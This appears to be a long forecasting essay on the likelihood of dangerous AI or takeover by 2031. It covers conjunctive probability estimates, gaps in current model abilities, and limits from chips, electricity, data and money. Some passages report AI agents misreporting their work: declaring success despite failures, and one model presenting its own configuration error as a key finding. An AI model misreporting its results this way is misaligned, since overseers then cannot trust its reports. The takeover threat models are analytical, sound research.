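The criticism usually goes by the name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave it in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a probability of 50% and multiplied them to get about a 2% chance of winning. When Yudkowsky wrote, during the 2016 US primaries, Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

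Trump won the nomination, which by itself does not prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it suggests that Silver had not considered how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to get through the first four stages.

Yudkowsky mainly objects that people use unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones. To judge the step on chips and power, for instance, a forecaster has to imagine a world that already has AGI algorithms, fast learning, low running costs and good robots. Investors in that world would have strong reasons to build chip factories. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know to use conditional probabilities tend to adjust too little, because an imagined surprise changes their beliefs less than a real one would.

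People also treat optional steps as required. If a step has a 30% chance of success and an independent alternative has a 50% chance, the probability of getting past that point is 65%. Using 30% instead would cut the final estimate by more than half.

Finally, people avoid probabilities near 1. For ten equally likely steps to have a joint probability of 50%, each needs a probability of about 93%, and for 90% each needs about 99%. Anyone who has read about the dangers of overconfidence will hesitate to write 99% ten times. A sceptic can therefore lower the estimate, deliberately or not, by splitting the same event into more steps. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives the rule of thumb that if people try to look reasonably uncertain at every step, an estimate with *n* steps drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six.

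Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this criticism and discussed it at length. They agree that progress in AI, running costs and manufacturing are strongly correlated, and they say their numbers already allow for this. Their 46% probability for chip production assumes that the earlier steps succeed, and it would have been far lower without that assumption. The criticism that some steps are optional mostly doesn't apply to their estimate, because their definition covers nearly all valuable work at human-level cost, which does require robots and a great many chips. It does apply to people who use their result for a different purpose.

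They may not have adjusted enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI, and that this should be among the most important considerations in any forecast. If AI systems did much of the research, several of the technical steps would become easier together. The later steps may also count some delays twice, because the 60% for algorithms is the probability that they arrive "on a suitable timeline", which already includes some of the ways that complicated projects run late.

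### The case for multiplying

The researcher Steven Byrnes coined the phrase "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the mistaken belief that the multiplication rule is wrong. The rule is a theorem of probability and holds for any number of steps. If the answer is too low, the forecaster has set at least one input too low or left out some routes to the outcome. Byrnes accepts that both errors happen, but complains that people cite the fallacy by name without finding the error.

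Readers of Yudkowsky's piece made a similar complaint about his other example, an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who multiplied many probabilities to judge whether cryonics would work. Yudkowsky had called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy, but several readers could not see which of the errors Kaufman had made. One reader, who had taken part in a large forecasting study called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This is one person's recollection, but it is some evidence against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

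Refusing to multiply the probabilities can also lead to error. In the conjunction fallacy, people rate a detailed story as more likely than a more general one that includes it, because the details make it vivid. A story in which AI automates research, improves rapidly, acquires a hostile aim and then escapes its owners sounds more convincing with each added detail, even though each one makes it less probable. An author who splits the story into steps at least has to defend every step.

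### When the steps share a cause

Conditional probabilities can matter a lot. Suppose dangerous AI requires ten steps, each with a 70% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

Now suppose that there are two kinds of world, each equally likely. In fast worlds AI research is easy and every step has a 95% chance of success. In slow worlds it is hard and every step has a 45% chance. Averaged over both kinds, each step still has a 70% chance. But the joint probability is now

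½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.45¹⁰ ≈ ½ × 0.599 + ½ × 0.0003 ≈ 0.30,

or about 30%, more than ten times as much. Almost all of it comes from the fast worlds.

Byrnes's point also holds here, because the multiplication rule gives the same answer when each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The first step has a 70% chance. If it succeeds, the world is more likely to be fast, so the second step has a 79% chance. The chances for the third, fourth and fifth steps are 86%, 90% and 93%, and those for later steps approach 95%. Multiplying all of these gives 30%. A forecaster who considers each step separately and assigns 70% to all of them would get the joint probability badly wrong, even though 70% is the correct average for each step.

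The example does not show that the true chance is high. If only one world in ten is fast, the joint probability is about 6%. The estimate depends mostly on a single judgement about how likely the fast worlds are, which is hard to see when it is spread across ten separate numbers. A sceptic who thinks fast worlds are very unlikely can defend a very low estimate.

Success in one step can also make success in another less likely. For example, robot makers and builders of data centres might compete for the same money or electricity. Two steps with a 70% chance each have a 49% chance of both succeeding if they are independent, but that could fall as low as 40% if they conflict. For AI the positive links between steps are probably stronger, since better AI and more investment would help with most of the technical steps. They would help much less with the steps about war, pandemics and regulation,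 and rapid progress might even provoke regulation.

### Arguments for catastrophe have many steps too

People who worry about AI also multiply. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from six premises, each conditional on those before it:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
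- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems that people deploy seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This grows until humans have permanently lost power (40%).
- The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

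The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. A sceptic can challenge the argument by doubting any premise or adding another. Only the first premise is mainly about whether developers can build the system. If a sceptic lowered its probability from 65% to 10% for a shorter period and left the others unchanged, the product would fall below 1%.

The multiple-stage charge is that the same estimate is too low because it multiplies many probabilities. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares worries that the 5% reflects the number of premises more than the evidence. His rule of thumb gives 1.6% for the six-premise version and 12.5% for a three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix, and the 5% lies between them. When Soares tested himself with quick numbers, he got a 77% chance of catastrophe with three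 premises and 69% with six, a drop of eight points from dividing the question more finely. But most of the gap between him and Carlsmith comes from disagreement about the premises.

Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctive. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack involves separate unlikely events, so a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. Other claims only look conjunctive because somebody has divided them into badly chosen premises. If one underlying factor drives several premises, Carlsmith recommends making that factor its own premise. For Trump, it could have been whether he was a very effective campaigner, and in the ten-step example it would be whether the world is fast.

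A more recent dispute followed the same lines. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.6% by estimating the chances of five ways humanity might escape one: nobody ever builds a superintelligent agent (10%), ordinary training makes it safe (70%), better safety methods do (70%), people shut it down after a near miss (60%), or it is unable to defeat humanity (20%). He said each number was conditional on the earlier escapes failing. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying so is not enough. Harms objected in particular to estimating every step from an outside view, meaning a general guess that ignores the details of the imagined world. The same habit could also make the risk look high. Someone who gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, only because 99% felt modest, would end up with a 63% chance of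 extinction.

The 2.6% is a forecast about the very distant future, and technical hurdles are only a small part of why it is so low. The two escapes that concern what AI can do leave a 72% chance of danger, and the other three, which concern safety and human responses, reduce it to 2.6%.

### Checks on a conjunctive estimate

A forecaster should define the outcome precisely enough to show which steps are necessary. For takeover, this usually means leaving out steps that only economic transformation requires, such as making AI labour as cheap as human labour. If there are several routes to the outcome, the forecaster should estimate the probability of each and add them, counting overlapping cases only once.

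Before estimating each step, it also helps to write down what the world would look like if the earlier steps had succeeded, and why they would have. If the same reason keeps appearing, it should be its own step, as Carlsmith suggests. The forecaster should settle the numbers before multiplying them, because it is tempting to adjust a few afterwards to make the total look reasonable. Repeating the exercise with fewer steps takes little effort, and a large change in the answer is a warning that the result depends on how the steps were divided.

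As a harder test, Soares proposes arguing for the opposite outcome in the same way. He imagines someone who thinks that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), making AI safe is fairly easy (75%) and researchers take safety seriously (60%). The product is a 22.5% chance of survival. If Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe were also right, there would be a 72.5% chance that humanity neither survives nor suffers a catastrophe, which is impossible. At least one of the lists must therefore be wrong. The survival list is open to the same objections as any other, because researchers might take safety more seriously if they had more time, and humanity might survive without all three conditions.

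An estimate is more trustworthy if its steps have dates, because people can check them as time passes. Each success should raise the probability of the remaining steps. In the ten-step example with fast and slow worlds, the chance of completing the last six steps is about 70% once the first four have succeeded. A forecaster who treated the steps as independent would still put it at 12%.

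## Abilities that today's systems are said to lack

The ten-step estimate gave developers a 60% chance of finding algorithms for transformative AGI by 2043. Many critics of current AI would put the chance much lower for the next five years, because they think present methods lack something essential. They think a language model can store a great deal of knowledge and still be unable to learn a job, understand how objects behave or tell a good experiment from a bad one, and that more training of the same kind will not help.

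A test can show that today's models lack an ability, but the score alone seldom shows why. Whether models in 2031 will still lack it depends on the reason.

### Learning on the job

In a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that language models don't learn on the job as people do. New employees are often not much use at first, but they become valuable over months as they absorb context, notice their own mistakes and find small improvements. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can use whatever is in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time), but between sessions it keeps only the notes that its software saves. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a pupil try once, sending the pupil away and giving the next pupil written instructions.

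Notes are a partial substitute for memory. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) relied on notes when they had AI agents attempt four research projects, but the agents still lost track of earlier decisions. The agents made up new settings instead of looking up the planned ones and misused functions defined earlier in the project. Session logs helped until they grew long.

Retraining is another substitute. Stewart reports that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. But this compares successive models, so it isn't evidence that any one of them learned by practising. Retraining works better for skills that many customers need than for knowledge that exists only inside one company. AI research may be an exception, because the laboratory doing the research also trains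 the models and could train each new one on records of the last one's work.

Patel's claim would be weaker if an agent started an unfamiliar office job, received only the feedback an employee normally gets, and did the job far better after three months than in its first week. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work.

### Learning from few examples

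People also seem to need much less data to learn from. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while a large model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, at least a hundred thousand times as many. The comparison overstates the gap in some ways, since evolution shaped the child's brain and the child also learns by seeing and touching things.

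A system that learns inefficiently can still master a skill if examples are plentiful, or if a computer can generate and check them. The inefficiency matters most where examples are rare and nothing scores the system's attempts.

Recent results fit this pattern. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out by playing. The software company MindStudio objects that OpenAI compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. It adds that the team behind the test called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning, but not proof of general intelligence. Models do less well when they have to infer a standard from examples. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch AI's graphic style and asked for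 a new chart. The model crammed in too much information, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple chart.

A developer could refute the claim that today's systems can't learn from few examples by training a model from scratch on about as much sound, text and video as a ten-year-old has encountered, and showing that it reasons like a ten-year-old. A weaker but more practical test would be whether a model can learn a skill absent from its training from a handful of demonstrations, without any score for its attempts.

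### Causal and physical understanding

LeCun's main objection is that predicting text does not teach a system how the world works. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that the system can plan by comparing them. In a 2022 paper he proposed building one by training on video and other sensory data, and he left Meta to found a company that pursues this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the related argument that language models never form a stable model even of a small world such as a chessboard, which is why they have recited the rules of chess and still made illegal moves. He favours combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

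*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for a gap of this kind. The Google team wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model on a small panel got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam exposes weaknesses but doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use. It has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. Four people tried one question from each family without tools, and the team dropped any family where fewer than three got it right. On the remaining questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time.

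The top five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter score, the share of families in which a model gets all 16 answers right, four for each of the four variants.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, mathematics and algorithms | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
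| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. People, in contrast, did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and algorithms. More reasoning helped the models little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points in mathematics and algorithms but by only 3.1 points in vision. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose key detail had changed, which is the kind of mistake Marcus would predict.

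This partly supports LeCun, since models are weakest on the kind of input he says they need more of. But a model that miscounts the keys on a ring is making a visual error, and may still understand that dropped keys fall. The weakness is also shrinking quickly. Claude's strict vision score doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra is now almost as consistent with pictures as with text.

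Marcus has named achievements that would change his mind. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that by 2029 AI would fail at least three of five tasks: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description, and translating mathematical proofs into computer-checkable form. AI looks close to managing the proof task, since Kelly and colleagues cite a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. Progress on the coding task is less clear, because the agents that moved Bun to a new programming language started from a working program rather than a layperson's description. Cooking is the most direct test of physical understanding, which success in mathematics or programming does little to demonstrate.

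### Reliability over long tasks

LeCun has also argued that systems which produce text one token at a time must become unreliable as their output gets longer, because the risk of error compounds. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance that every token is right is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

Small differences do compound in this way in *Humanity's First Exam*. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers must be right. But multiplying single-try success rates exaggerates the effect for Astra, the best model. Astra scores 97.8% on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right on about 70% of questions, but it does so on 92.4%, because most of its mistakes fall on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time.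 It is also unclear whether people would be more consistent, because Kelly and colleagues did not ask the same person to answer a question repeatedly.

Agents can also find and repair their own mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but catches 95% of those errors in time, its effective error rate is 0.05%, and its chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from almost zero to 61%. Programming suits this approach because an agent can run its code and see whether it passes the tests, which helps explain how agents could convert Bun so quickly.

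Passing tests is not always enough, however. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Long tasks are therefore hardest for AI when mistakes are difficult to detect. If agents completed month-long projects that had no automatic check about as often as skilled staff do, that would answer most of the reliability objection.

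### Research judgement

Research often can't be checked automatically. Someone has to decide which question is worth asking, whether an experiment tests it, and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. Trehan and Chopra tested how far AI could get with little human help. They assigned six AI agents to successive stages of machine-learning research, from finding an idea to outlining the paper, and used the coding agent Claude Code to run the experiments. They started from more than 135 published papers and settled on four ideas.

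AI agents attempted four research projects, and three failed. One of these required an agent to build a new planning method into a model of a simulated world. When training hit time limits with only 1% of the steps complete, the agent switched to a simpler standard method, abandoning the idea the experiment was meant to test. Agents also declared success despite obvious failures. The fourth project showed why one way of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) does not work. A conference for AI-written research accepted the resulting paper, one of 48 chosen from 254 valid submissions. But humans toned down the paper's claims, and they also ended most of the failed experiments. Four attempts are a small sample, and the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025.

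Trehan and Chopra quote a possible explanation from the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had worked with GPT-5 Pro. Published mathematics rarely explains why an obvious approach fails, so models are trained on few examples of dead ends and rely too much on existing methods. More published text would not fix this, but training models on records of their own failed attempts might help.

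Epoch AI tested much newer models on its own work. According to Stewart, the October 2026 version of the test gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results as it would judge an employee's. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

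In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that all six models also failed the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the most important findings. The test has few tasks and reflects one organisation's taste. Epoch also removed a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began to do it acceptably most of the time, so by design the test keeps only tasks that AI cannot yet do.

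Other tests also indicate that research is not yet automated. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026), also at Epoch, concludes from early evidence that it cannot. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that compute was not the bottleneck for the AI researchers it examined. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scores only 12% on *GDPx*, a benchmark of professional work in 11 fields, including AI research and chip design.

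The gap in judgement would close if agents could choose their own questions and design their own experiments, and other researchers then built on the results. Agents would also have to do this without people quietly discarding the failures, as they did for Trehan and Chopra.

### A claimed proof that human-level AI is intractable

All of these gaps could in principle close with better methods. But van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that no method of machine learning, present or future, can feasibly produce human-like AI from data. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind".

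Their argument imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions. She can draw perfect samples from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with the ways humans might behave in them, and she can use any learning method. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit, that picks a possible human behaviour more often than chance. In symbols, the program *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

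Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in *s*, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. The margin *ε*(*n*) may be small, but it must not shrink faster than some power of 1/*n*. Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, but her chance of success must also not shrink faster than some power of 1/*n*.

The proof then links this task to a problem known to be NP-hard. The problem starts with sample questions and their yes-or-no answers. Either a short program can predict every answer, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and the goal is to determine which. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the samples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which almost all computer scientists believe is impossible.

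Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the distribution *D* describes human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The hard cases in the proof may look nothing like human behaviour. A learning method could work well on human data and fail on those cases, so its success would not solve the hard problem.

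Guerzhoy shows the error by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright images from dark ones, a trivial task. Machines can learn these tasks because the data have structure and a suitable learning method uses it.

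Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that the distribution is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample it efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows far too much, including behaviour generated by a cryptographic code that no learner could crack. Another possible reply is that humans can follow any algorithm, including ones whose output nobody could learn to predict. But people have limited working memory, and when they use pen and paper, the written steps may make the algorithm easier to learn. Guerzhoy does not prove that human-level AI is feasible, and he thinks that a future proof that it is infeasible would have to define human-like behaviour precisely.

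The theorem also describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but it doesn't specify a level of complexity at which learning becomes infeasible. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that current systems look impressive but say their performance cannot scale up. That would rule out dangerous AI by 2031 only if the limit were just beyond current systems, which the proof does not show.

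A similar argument exists for mathematics. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) examines the case that finding proofs is inherently hard because the general problem, which covers infinitely many statements, is computationally complex. The general problem is still complex, but that does not show that any particular theorem is beyond AI. Mathematicians care about a small and unusual part of that infinite set, and AI has turned out to be very good at proving statements in it.

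### What the mathematics results count for

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof unsettled many people in the industry. Kelly and colleagues note that a computer has also verified the AI-assisted work on fluid flow. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

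These results are strong evidence against the claims that language models only recombine what they have read and that errors must ruin any long chain of reasoning. They also weaken the claim that models lack judgement, since proving a famous conjecture requires choosing good intermediate steps. But people had already chosen the question, and a model can use a proof checker to verify each step, neither of which is true of most machine learning research.

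People who expect fast progress argue that whenever AI masters a task that critics said needed real understanding, the critics name another. Sceptics reply that mastering each task did not bring the general ability it was supposed to require. Chess is the classic example, because the program that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. Today's models are far more general, but the sceptics' reply still has some force, since the models that lead on mathematics and on the Epoch Capabilities Index failed Epoch's office tasks.

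Performance on one task is weak evidence about an AI's other abilities. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not show that an AI can run a laboratory, and failing to count coffee mugs is weak evidence that it cannot do research, write malicious software or deceive people. A sceptic who wants to rule out takeover has to identify an ability that takeover needs and test for it.

### From lacking an ability now to lacking it in 2031

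Several of the measured gaps are closing fast. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, and in 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. It still fell short on about five projects in six, and the results are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of when it will match professionals on most projects.

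A gap is more likely to last if it has survived large increases in scale and there is a known reason why training does not close it. Poor vision does not meet these conditions, since newer models of the same general kind interpret images much better. The inability to retain new learning after release is more likely to last, because it has persisted through every generation of large language models and because changing a network's weights to add knowledge can damage what it learned earlier. Still, notes, longer context and frequent retraining may work well enough as substitutes, and a new method could arrive suddenly. Research judgement is harder to classify because models have improved at it, but nobody has an easy and reliable way to score it, which makes it difficult to train.

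The critics' estimates vary widely. Patel gives even odds that AI will have human-like learning on the job by 2032, which implies a large chance that it arrives within the window. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who thinks language models are a dead end, gave a 25% chance in 2024 that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030. LeCun said that year that his research plan would take at least a decade to reach human-level AI, and probably much longer.

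A forecaster might put the chance of dangerous AI by the end of 2031 at 40%, assuming no essential ability is missing. If dangerous AI requires human-like learning on the job, Patel's odds would lower that forecast to a little under 20%. If the forecaster instead takes LeCun's view to mean a 95% chance that the missing ability won't arrive in time, the forecast falls to 2%. Missing abilities therefore settle the question only for someone about that confident that they won't arrive in time. LeCun's estimate only weakly supports such confidence, because it describes how long his own plan would take, not how soon another approach might succeed.

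## Limits on chips, electricity, data and money

Even if present methods could produce an AI with every ability a takeover requires, developers might be unable to afford or build the computers needed to train it by 2031. AI has improved largely because companies have used more chips, electricity, data and money every year. None of these can grow several-fold a year for long, but people disagree about when growth will slow and how much that would delay dangerous AI.

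### How fast the inputs have grown

Progress needs growing inputs because of a pattern called a scaling law. As developers train models of a given design with more compute, pretraining loss falls smoothly, but each further step down takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Steady gains therefore require exponential growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives recent growth rates:

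| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model (since 2020) | 5-fold |
| Cost of training it | 3.5-fold |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips (since 2023) | 1.49-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter (since 2024) | 2.5-fold |

The first three figures are consistent, since 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

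The last figure limits how long the trend can continue, because the largest training runs have been growing faster than the supply of new chips. At these rates, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power would double every year. If that share is 3% now, it would reach 100% in about five years. Growth would have to slow well before then, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

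The best-known study of these limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024. Epoch AI examined whether electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (unavoidable delays inside a training run) would let training compute keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used.

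*Trends in AI* now puts compute growth at fivefold a year, a little faster than the rate that study tested. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which expects fast progress, also allows for roughly another 10,000-fold increase before power and other limits bind. At fivefold a year, that would take just under six years, until around the end of 2030. Optimists and sceptics can therefore agree that compute growth will probably slow near the end of the five-year window, but optimists expect AI to have changed a great deal by then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the compute for running AI all keep growing until scaling ends, their product will rise a hundred-billion-fold within a decade.

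### Chips

To make an AI chip, manufacturers attach high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory, to a processor in a process called advanced packaging. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the hardware behind AI video, reports that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of both the world's advanced packaging capacity and its high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. AI companies can therefore get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, although newer AI chips will probably take a larger share of that production. These companies have almost nobody left to outbid for packaging and memory, so the supply of both can grow only as fast as manufacturers expand.

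A chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so one begun today would open between late 2029 and late 2031. Most chips available to developers before the end of 2031 will come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

This hasn't stopped growth so far, partly because chips keep getting more powerful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that they have been growing faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that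 means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than the threefold annual growth from 2023 to 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, if investment continues, chip production could support training runs 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, ten times what the current trend requires. That leaves a margin for error, but the estimate concerns the largest runs, and a company that put most of its chips into one run would have fewer left for research. There are also some signs of scarcity. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute might be trending upwards, which would happen if better algorithms raised the value of each chip faster than factories could supply more.

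### Electricity and construction

As of 2025, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, even though chips were becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that pace, the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says planned construction can probably support about 10 gigawatts.

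The largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt. If the largest training run also needs about that much power, and its demand doubles every year, it would pass 10 gigawatts in the spring of 2030. Electricity may therefore start to limit training in the last two years of the window. Developers could respond by spreading a run over several sites or by making it last longer, though both have drawbacks.

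Construction time might slow growth earlier. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as the typical construction time for a very large site. Longer construction also makes investment riskier, because a company must commit money years before it knows what the computers will earn.

The same article gave late 2029 or 2030 as the date for Meta's Hyperion site. Epoch AI now projects that Hyperion will have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest site. Epoch also now estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A company could start building one as late as 2029 and still use it within the window, if it could get the chips and the power.

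### Training data

Larger models also need more text. Under a scaling rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the best use of 100 times as much compute is to make the model about ten times larger and train it on about ten times as much text. If compute grows fivefold each year, training would need 2.2 times as much text each year, and the amount people write does not grow that fast.

Data also seems to have contributed a lot to past progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's published model design from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text dataset. They trained small models on these combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so a new design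 did not need new data to be useful.

If the supply of good text stops growing, the larger of these two sources of progress could stall. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* forecasts much more compute by 2031, but suggests that text may already be too scarce for training with the compute of 2026 and will very likely be too scarce for the compute of 2028 to 2030.

However, the experiment may exaggerate how much data quality matters at the frontier. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, twenty billion times fewer than the largest run that Epoch judged feasible by 2030 in a 2024 study. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit greatly from careful filtering, while large ones can learn from a lot of mediocre text. Patel and Han also argue that the main benefit of new designs was to make very large training runs possible, which a test on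 small models cannot measure.

Developers can repeat the text they have, but repeating a small, heavily filtered collection dozens of times works worse than using a larger one of lower average quality. Laboratories also widely use existing models to generate synthetic data, but Patel and Han did not test how well it substitutes for human text, which they consider a crucial open question. Reinforcement learning needs less human text, so a shortage would be most serious if intelligence comes mainly from pretraining, as OpenAI's Pachocki thinks.

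### Money

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year. OpenAI's is growing threefold a year and is expected to reach $50 billion in 2026.

These rates cannot last until 2031. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling, it would reach about $450 billion in 2028 and $12 trillion in 2031, roughly 40% of the present output of the United States. Anthropic's would exceed total US output. Sceptics sometimes say that AI will "run out of GDP". Their arithmetic is sound, so growth in spending will probably have to slow markedly by about 2029 or 2030.

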